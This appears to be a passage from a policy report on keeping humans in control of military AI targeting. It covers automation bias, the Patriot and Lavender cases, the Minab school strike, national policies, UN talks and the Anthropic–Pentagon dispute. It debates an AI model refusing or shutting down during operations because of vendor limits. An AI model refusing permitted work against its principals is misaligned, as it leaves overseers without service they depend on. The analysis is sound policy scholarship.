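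People don't always defer to machines. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias gave experts tasks that suited their work, and similar studies that did find it had much weaker evidence for it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people may not notice, or admit, that advice has influenced them.

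CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that the design of a cockpit's interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. A targeting officer is also an expert, but may have 29 seconds to decide and see only what the software displays. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should test the model together with its operators, data, command structure and pace of work, because a model that performs acceptably on a benchmark may behave very differently in a hurried headquarters.

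### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft had not answered the electronic request to identify itself. The battery's crew fired in what it believed was self-defence. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews had trained to recognise generic threats rather than to spot false alarms.

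On 2 April, another battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the Patriot system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready as a precaution. The officer did not intend to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with about 60 Patriot units, so the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen.

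Patriot crews faced a harder problem than the reviewer in the strait, because a real missile could have killed them within moments. Their experience is therefore better evidence about defensive weapons than about planned strikes, where commanders could often give reviewers more time than they do.

### Israel's Lavender system

The best-known account of hurried review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. *AI in military decision support systems* (2025) covers Lavender along with two other Israeli systems, Gospel and Where's Daddy.

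According to Israeli intelligence officers, the AI system Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. The army had checked a sample and knew about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong. Even so, some officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

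Checking the target's sex can catch only some errors. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. Many of these would be men, so the check would miss them. To catch such errors, the officers needed to know why the software had marked someone, but by this account they were not required to look at the underlying intelligence.

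The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of operatives the army could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target met the definitions in international law and the army's own restrictions.

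The two accounts disagree about what the software did. They may disagree less about the review, because a directive can require an independent examination and officers under pressure may still spend only 20 seconds on it. Outsiders would need the records of individual decisions to know how the reviews were done. The six officers' testimony is detailed and serious evidence that some reviews involved almost no scrutiny, but it can't establish how common such reviews were across the war.

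### AI and targeting in the Iran war

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Military Times reports that Maven generated hundreds of sets of strike coordinates in that time and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes a more limited role, in which Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. If software did draft the legal justifications, the lawyers reviewing them started from an argument for the strike.

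That day, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media give a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

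Two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that the US military's preliminary inquiry had found the military responsible for the strike on the school. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base, but satellite images show that a wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, has confirmed that AI helped his staff process information during the campaign, and said that humans made the final decisions about what to strike. This doesn't establish what AI did in the school strike.

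Most of what the public knows about how the error happened comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's findings. The officials said the main targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

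Maven's role is disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Officials also said that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were at fault.

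No public evidence shows that a machine decided by itself to attack the school. Three senior Democratic senators demanded an investigation in September, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish the AI failures they cited. The Pentagon's own report might settle some of this, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold it at least until after the elections. Records may not help either. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* says the Pentagon claimed it couldn't determine whether it had used AI in 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly killed civilians.

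Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, people did not simply trust the machine, and may have expected one program to catch the error while ignoring alerts that did catch it. A reviewer who is short of time can trust a recommendation too much and dismiss a warning too easily, because both get the target approved sooner.

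Minab also shows why more reviewers may add little protection. Suppose five people in a row each catch 60 percent of the errors that reach them. If they catch errors independently, only about 1 percent of errors (0.4⁵) get past all five. But if all five consult a database that lists a school as a military facility and the first person misses the error, the other four probably will too. According to the officials, the target passed through at least five kinds of reviewer, who shared the same false belief.

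Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault reduced the time for finalising targets, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 in a matter of days. Human goal setting and human approval are supposed to be two safeguards, but here the goal people set seems to have weakened the approval process.

### Whether the human in the loop is an illusion

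The neuroscientist Uri Maoz thinks the problem goes deeper than a shortage of time. In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, published in the Italian edition of MIT Technology Review in April 2026, Maoz (2026) calls human intervention in an AI-based war an illusion, because people don't fully understand how AI works inside. According to a reply on the forum LessWrong, *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, he sees an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what its overseer can understand before the weapon fires.

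1. A person controls a strike by approving it only if that person understands what the system is trying to achieve.
2. People do not understand the inner workings of advanced AI well enough to know this.
3. Therefore approving such a system's recommendations does not give a person control over them.

In the strait, a program might recommend striking a launcher parked beside a fuel depot. The reviewer sees that the launcher is real, that it is a lawful target and that the estimated civilian harm is acceptable, and approves the strike. But the program may have ranked that launcher first because a fire at the depot would stop the town's traffic and make the other launchers easier to find. In that case, the reviewer has also approved an attack on the town's fuel supply without knowing it.

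The argument is strong for plans like this one, where the reason for a recommendation changes what the strike is meant to do. It explains the Minab strike less well. The LessWrong reply points out that open satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building, so nobody had to understand a neural network to discover the school. The reviewers didn't know the building was a school, and a target list drawn up by hand from the same database entry could have led to the same strike.

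The opening premise also sets a stricter standard than people apply to one another. A commander can't observe a subordinate's thoughts, but can ask questions, compare the answers with other evidence and review the subordinate's past behaviour. Reviewers could do much of this with a machine, although its explanation may not match the calculation behind its recommendation. Past behaviour is also a less reliable guide in new situations, which are common in war.

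Another version of the illusion argument is about human behaviour rather than hidden intentions. According to a 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, people in machine-speed systems will create shortcuts. They may approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to AI, change settings without permission or even deceive their superiors. A reviewer with 29 seconds per target could approve a batch of fifty after checking two, and all fifty would be recorded as human approvals. These shortcuts are a prediction about future wars, but the accounts from Gaza suggest how they could begin.

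Defenders of human review reply that people still do a great deal. Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* says that analysts verify intelligence, legal teams review strikes and commanders make the final decision. The retired US general David Deptula, in an interview with Task & Purpose, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Both accurately describe who has authority, but the target in Minab reportedly passed through these same steps, so the existence of the steps doesn't show that they work.

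Human review can work if the reviewer has enough time, independent information and the authority to refuse. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He correctly reported it as a false alarm. He knew that the warning system was new, and he doubted that a real American attack would begin with only five missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed a launch either. Petrov had only minutes, but he had reasons to doubt the warning that did not come from the system itself, and his judgement could affect what happened next.

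Targeting staff could also spend more time on the nominations that seemed riskier. If the ten reviewers spent 10 seconds on each of the 9,000 that seemed safest, they would have 3.3 minutes for each of the other 1,000. This would help a great deal if the dangerous cases were easy to recognise, but Minab's label had high confidence throughout the process, so the school might well have been among the 9,000. To catch an error like that, a reviewer would have to look at a recent image of every site, even those nobody doubted, and 10 seconds is hardly enough for that.

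Reviewers would need the power to refuse a day's list because it is too long, as well as to reject individual targets. If a proper check takes 4.8 minutes, ten people can do at most 1,000 a day. A commander who wants 10,000 strikes has to find more reviewers, hit fewer targets or accept more dead civilians. That choice is part of setting the operation's goals, and a reviewer who can only approve or reject each target doesn't get to make it.

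## What states and companies have promised

None of the best-known official promises about military AI explicitly limits goal-setting to people. Most concern weapons and reserve some part of the decision to use force for people. A few concern nuclear weapons, where deciding to strike also means deciding what the war is for. Companies have added their own conditions, and one company's conditions have led to a court fight with the US government.

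### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to make sure that the people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that this wording did not change in 2023 and has been central to the American position in UN talks.

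The sentence covers what engineers must design a weapon to make possible, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. An essay in Providence, an American magazine on Christianity and foreign policy, criticizes Pentagon officials for repeatedly telling worried audiences that policy always requires a human in the loop, when it never has. The essay adds that the phrase is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which loop. A fighter pilot who fires an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991, finds an aircraft on radar, decides that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then picks up the aircraft with its own radar and works out how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop only if the loop includes the release.

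The vagueness of "appropriate" has some advantages. A Phalanx gun on the open sea needs less human judgement for each shot than a drone hunting launchers near the port town, and a single fixed rule would suit neither. But the directive never defines the word, and the department that wants the weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new version for missing a chance to clarify it.

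Other definitions in the directive are more exact. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank doesn't. In the strait, a missile sent to attack three launchers that an operator selected on a screen would be semi-autonomous, while one that searches the coast for any launcher of that model would be autonomous.

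An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Among other things, the officials must verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request the operator's input. This slightly protects human control over goals, because a commander who limits a weapon to one beach until 6 a.m. also limits the harm the operation may cause.

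Weapons exempt from this review include semi-autonomous weapons, and weapons that defend ships, bases or drones against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to mines or cyber capabilities. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that it binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

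The directive exempts systems that are not weapons, which is its most important exclusion for goal setting. Its requirement of human judgement therefore doesn't cover a program that picks three plans out of 200 for the commander, or an agent that drafts the target list. Both could shape the operation's aims far more than any missile does.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, gives the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. No revised directive appears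 to have been published by late November, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

The memorandum requires the updated directive to provide for "deliberate adoption" of AI, and the systems to fit the chain of command and the memorandum's other policies. It criticises rival countries for neglecting human oversight, but never mentions human judgement over the use of force. A new directive could therefore keep, strengthen or drop the old phrase about human judgement and still do what the president asked.

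Two of the memorandum's definitions come closer to goal setting than anything in the directive. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". It also calls for AI to be steerable, meaning that people can shape a system's behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". Together, these suggest that people have the authority and machines receive the objectives. But the memorandum doesn't specify who must give a machine its objectives. A program that faithfully carried out tasks written by a planning program would still be steerable. The memorandum also states that nobody can enforce it in court.

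### Britain, China and Russia

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon in real time or only set its operating limits beforehand. The policy is not a statute, and it covers the use of force, not the choice of aims.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that British officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The two states in the delegation game reason the same way, each giving up human approval because it expects the other to. It's hard to tell how much would change, because the 2022 policy already allows an officer to be involved in a weapon's attacks by setting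 its area, hours and target type, without choosing any of the targets.

China has called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons hardly any army would want. In a 2018 paper for the UN's expert group, China described weapons that are lethal, work without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do more than people expect. A swarm that chose its own targets in the strait for 72 hours would fall outside this definition if its operators could recall it. Chinese diplomats also made clear that the ban would apply to use, not development. China has since said more generally that weapons should stay under human control. These diplomatic positions don't show what the Chinese military's own orders require.

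Russia agrees that people should control weapons but wants each state to decide how. It argues that existing international law is enough and opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A promise that lets each government define control protects very little, since a government could claim to control a weapon that someone switches on and then leaves unsupervised.

### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House. This statement comes closer to protecting human goal setting than the rules on autonomous weapons do, because a leader who uses a nuclear weapon decides what the war is for and how many people may die. But it isn't a treaty and provides no way to check whether either country keeps its word. Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than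 China, was not part of it.

The promise covers the decision but not the information behind it. Suppose warning software reports incoming missiles, and planning software offers a president three responses, all nuclear. A human would still make the decision, so both governments would have kept their promise, even though software had chosen the options.

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review goes further, committing the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, as quoted in Providence. The word "informing" ought to extend the commitment to warnings of an attack as well as the launch. That wouldn't guarantee much if the human merely passed on the software's assessment, but it would leave room for an officer like Petrov to doubt the assessment. The review states one administration's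 policy, which the next can replace.

Congress put a related principle into law in December 2024. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 says that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons. A president can't repeal an act of Congress alone, so this is harder to reverse than the posture review. But the act states a policy without setting a penalty, and it protects the execution of the president's decision more than the deliberation before it. Congress did not pass a 2023 bill, introduced by Senator Edward Markey and others, that would have denied money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

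### The United Nations process

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules. According to the Turkish news site Anews, the experts did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

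The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and didn't settle that question either. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty remained possible. But Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. According to Anews, the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one at once.

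One argument for a binding treaty is that people who use these weapons can't easily judge whether an attack will be lawful if they don't know exactly what it will hit. Existing law forbids an attack on the port town that would do excessive harm to civilians, but it doesn't explicitly require a person to consider that particular attack. A treaty could add that requirement. The UN human rights office also warns that weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. A treaty with a way to check compliance could help governments that, like those in the delegation game, would prefer restraint but don't trust their rivals.

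The United States opposes a treaty on the grounds that the law of war already covers these weapons. An indiscriminate attack is a crime whether a gunner or a program aims the missile, so the United States has preferred non-binding principles and its own reviews of new weapons. It has also argued at the UN that autonomous functions can spare civilians by making weapons more accurate, and a treaty written too early might ban features that would have saved lives. An opponent could also sign a treaty and secretly violate it, leaving a law-abiding army slower than the opponent's.

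The argument from existing law is much more convincing about results than about who should decide. If a machine hit exactly the targets a careful officer would have chosen, there would be little basis for objecting under existing law, but people who want a human to decide would still object. The worry about cheating is harder to answer. It counts against a treaty nobody can verify, and also against the non-binding promises the United States prefers, which are just as easy to break and easier to abandon.

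The convention decides by consensus, so a few opponents can block a rule that most countries want. According to Anews, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call in October to negotiate an instrument, and campaigners counted more than 95 that supported a treaty at the conference. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Supporters could turn to the General Assembly, where no single country can block them. They might get a stricter treaty there, but the countries with the most autonomous weapons might refuse to join it, just as the United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

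Even a strict treaty of this kind would barely limit goal setting, because the talks are about weapons that select and attack targets. A program that recommends war aims to a minister would fall outside them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon uses alongside Maven, tried to keep two limits on military use. According to its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers and in September asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare".

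"Warfare" is broader than "weapons", so the second limit might stop an AI agent from running a deadly campaign as well as a missile from choosing its own targets. But it still concerns killing without human control, so a military staff could respect it and use Claude to draft an operation's objectives, as long as people made the decisions to kill.

OpenAI accepted different terms within days of Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits. The contract language OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the company's AI for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI argued that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to them wouldn't weaken it. The company also planned to run its models only in the cloud, not on board weapons.

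The cloud restriction could matter because a drone that has lost its radio link can't consult a distant model. But the clause gives little protection, because it applies only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires a design that allows human judgement, which is not the same as requiring human control. The 2023 version of the directive doesn't require human approval, so freezing it in that form doesn't add such a requirement.

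### The dispute in court

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, he met Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and on 6 March his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump told the whole federal government to stop using them.

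Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record "slim". Lin found that officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. Her order also blocked the government-wide ban.

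The Washington appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both decisions can stand because the cases involve different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or manipulation by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority thought that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, and that the company's motives didn't matter. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on safety. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that the majority took seriously the risk that an over-restricted model could shut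 down during an operation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided, and Morse thought a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The September ruling therefore remains the latest in that case, and it settles whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier under one law but not whether people must control autonomous weapons.

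### Whether a supplier should set limits

Anthropic's terms face a serious democratic objection. The America First Policy Institute, a group allied with Trump that supported the government in court, argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor who can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even without meaning any harm. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, just as they can't remove a machine. If Claude declined to help plan a strike in hour 60 of the strait operation, merchant sailors might die because of a limit that no elected person had chosen. The June memorandum turned this objection into policy by telling agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's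 approval.

Anthropic's defenders reply that refusing to sell something is different from commanding an army. The government could have ended the contract in the ordinary way, as an account in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes, and bought another model. Anthropic also said that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is a judgment about its product and not about war policy. An engineer who won't certify a bridge for heavy lorries isn't setting transport policy. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials told the court that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

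The objection has little force against a limit written into a contract, because officials can read it before they rely on the system and turn down the deal if they don't accept it. The objection is much stronger against a limit that a company could change in the middle of a war, or one that comes from a model's training and has effects nobody can fully predict. The appeals court's majority put Claude in this second group, while Judge Lin saw no basis for expecting sabotage.

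If only three companies could build a good enough model and all three imposed the same limit, the government would have little choice but to accept it. But if the government can blacklist a company for stating a limit openly, other companies may stop proposing limits, and officials will hear less about what the models can't safely do. Congress could avoid both problems by writing the limit into law, because elected representatives would then have set it.

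| Promise | What it reserves for people | Legal force | Exceptions and gaps | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Internal Pentagon policy | Leaves out software that isn't a weapon; exempts many defensive weapons from senior review; allows waivers | Use of force, in part |
| US memorandum (June 2026) | Authority, through a chain of command made up of individuals | Presidential order that nobody can enforce in court | Doesn't say who must give machines their objectives | Goal setting, weakly |
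| British policy (2022) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in attacks | Government policy, which officials may relax | Setting a weapon's limits in advance can be enough | Use of force, in part |
| Chinese position | Control over weapons; a ban on using fully autonomous ones | Diplomatic position | A weapon that people can switch off falls outside the ban | Use of force, barely |
| Russian position | Control in whatever form each state chooses | Diplomatic position | Each state defines control for itself | Neither, in practice |
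| US–China statement (2024) | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement | Doesn't cover warnings or the list of options | Both, for nuclear weapons only |
| US Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision | Policy that a later administration can replace | The human may simply pass on the software's assessment | Both, for nuclear weapons only |
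| US defence act (December 2024) | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | Statement of policy in a statute | No penalty | Use of nuclear force |
| UN mandate (2027–2028) | Nothing yet | Undecided | Any one state can block a binding protocol | Neither yet; the talks concern force |
| Anthropic's terms | Control over lethal warfare | Contract terms that the Pentagon rejected | Would allow Claude to draft objectives | Use of force |
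| OpenAI's terms | Control of autonomous weapons where other rules already require it | Contract | Existing policy doesn't require approval of each strike | Use of force, weakly |

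## How a promise of human involvement can be kept and checked

Most official promises about military AI use words such as "involvement" or "judgement", so an inspector can't tell from them what to look for. One response is to replace the usual vocabulary entirely.

### Giving up the loop

In *The End of the Loop*, published in a Georgetown University law journal, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US military should stop judging AI by whether a person is in, on or out of a loop. He shares the Providence essay's complaint that the answer depends on where somebody draws the loop. One of his examples is the US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman", an unmanned aircraft that will take directions from a fighter pilot. It isn't obvious whether a pilot who gives a general instruction and leaves the rest to software is in the loop.

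The loop terms also set no standard for what the person does. DiNapoli cites three law professors who list nine roles for a human in the loop, from correcting errors to merely keeping a job. A person authorises engagements by C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, but a former operator said the time available was close to the limit of human reactions.

Focusing on the person at the controls can also hide other people's mistakes. In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody who developed or introduced the system is known to have faced consequences.

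DiNapoli would instead call human control meaningful if a person keeps "the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father who, after years of teaching, trusts his own child to stop at the road but may have to grab a neighbour's child. Similarly, thorough testing could justify less supervision in battle.

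He would apply this standard to target development as well as to weapons. In 2020, the US Army tested three programs that worked in sequence. TITAN combined intelligence, Prometheus generated target coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. None of them is a weapon, so the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover them. Including target development is the most useful part of his proposal for goal setting, because that is where staff choose many of an operation's intermediate goals.

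The weakness of DiNapoli's standard is that inspectors could hardly ever show that a government had broken it. He thinks people can keep meaningful control of C-RAM even in fully automatic mode, because engineers wrote and tested its rules. He also rejects a requirement that people be able to intervene, though three of the four earlier definitions he compares include one. And he doesn't say how much more of one human role would make up for less of another. A ministry that removed its reviewers could therefore claim that extra testing had made up for them, and no inspector could prove otherwise. The ICRC doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control during operation.

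DiNapoli defends the vagueness of his standard by comparing it to the "reasonable person" in negligence law. But judges have made that idea more precise over a great many cases, and they rarely hear cases about targeting.

It is much simpler to check whether a weapon can fire without approval, and an engineer with access to the software can do it. Even a hurried reviewer can sometimes refuse, slow things down or tell an inquiry what happened. DiNapoli's objections show only that a human in the loop is not enough, so it makes sense for armed forces to keep the requirement as a minimum where there is time to meet it, and to add to it.

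### What makes a promise testable

A promise to "keep humans in control of the strikes" is too vague for anyone to prove that a force broke it. If the force instead promised that the deputy air commander would approve every strike within two kilometres of the port town, a single strike without that approval would break the promise. The table states seven safeguards for the strait in similarly specific terms, using invented figures.

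| Safeguard | Promise in the strait | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the function and the responsible person | The deputy air commander approves each strike near the town | A strike waits if the deputy is asleep or busy and has no named substitute |
| Limit the area, duration, target types and number of attacks | Launchers only, on one stretch of coast, until 6 a.m., with at most four attacks | A pause after every four attacks |
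| Decide again after a change | The joint commander approves any new objective, weight or model | Minutes for a weight, perhaps weeks for a model |
| Cap nominations | Each reviewer gets at most 12 an hour | Ten reviewers handle 120 an hour, and the rest wait |
| Give reviewers separate information | Each reviewer sees a recent picture that the software didn't use | Perhaps six minutes per target |
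| Record refusals as well as approvals | Each entry has a time, a name and a reason | About 15 seconds per decision |
| Stop safely when contact is lost | A drone that loses its link picks no new target and returns | Some attacks never happen |

A named person without the power to refuse is of little use except as someone for a later inquiry to blame. Representative Don Bacon said at a congressional hearing in May 2025 that the Defense Department had plenty of principals but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

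The limit on the number of attacks does the most to contain a fault. Software that mistakes refrigerated lorries for launchers could hit every such lorry on the coast overnight, but with a limit of four attacks it would stop until a person had looked at the results. Attacking ten launchers would mean renewing permission twice, which would take 20 minutes out of 72 hours if each renewal took ten minutes. A limit on area can hinder the force more, because a launcher driving at 60 km/h crosses a five-kilometre zone in five minutes, after which the weapon may not attack it.

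The rule about changes is the most closely connected to goal setting because the weights are part of the goal. Software can enforce the rule with a digest, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its digest will almost certainly change. If the digest of the current weights or model differs from the approved one, the program stops planning until the commander signs again. Comparing digests takes less than a second, but properly testing a new model could take long enough to conflict with Hegseth's aim of fielding models within 30 days of their release.

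A system's behaviour can also change when its software hasn't. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns that unexpected behaviour could corrupt how a battle-management system pursues its goals, making its targeting inaccurate. Approvals should therefore expire after a fixed time, even if nobody has changed the software.

A cap on nominations reduces speed the most, since it limits the whole force to the pace of its reviewers, but anyone with the log can check it by counting nominations. A promise of "sufficient time for deliberation", which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control called for in 2014, is much harder to check. The cap has to be hourly, because staff could meet a daily one by sending a whole day's nominations in the last hour. Even an hourly cap doesn't ensure that a reviewer spends the five minutes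 deliberating.

DiNapoli argues that a person needn't repeat all of a machine's work to control it, just as a conductor needn't play every instrument. But a conductor can hear a wrong note without asking the violinist, while a reviewer can catch the machine's mistake only with information from a source other than the machine. Getting that information may take a drone away from the search, so the force will miss some launchers that move quickly.

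Delay can also save lives. In one of DiNapoli's hypothetical cases, an autonomous drone follows enemy fighters through a crowded street, attacks when they reach a quieter one, and kills several civilians. The attack may well be lawful, but one block further on it would have killed no civilians. A human reviewer who took another minute might have saved those civilians.

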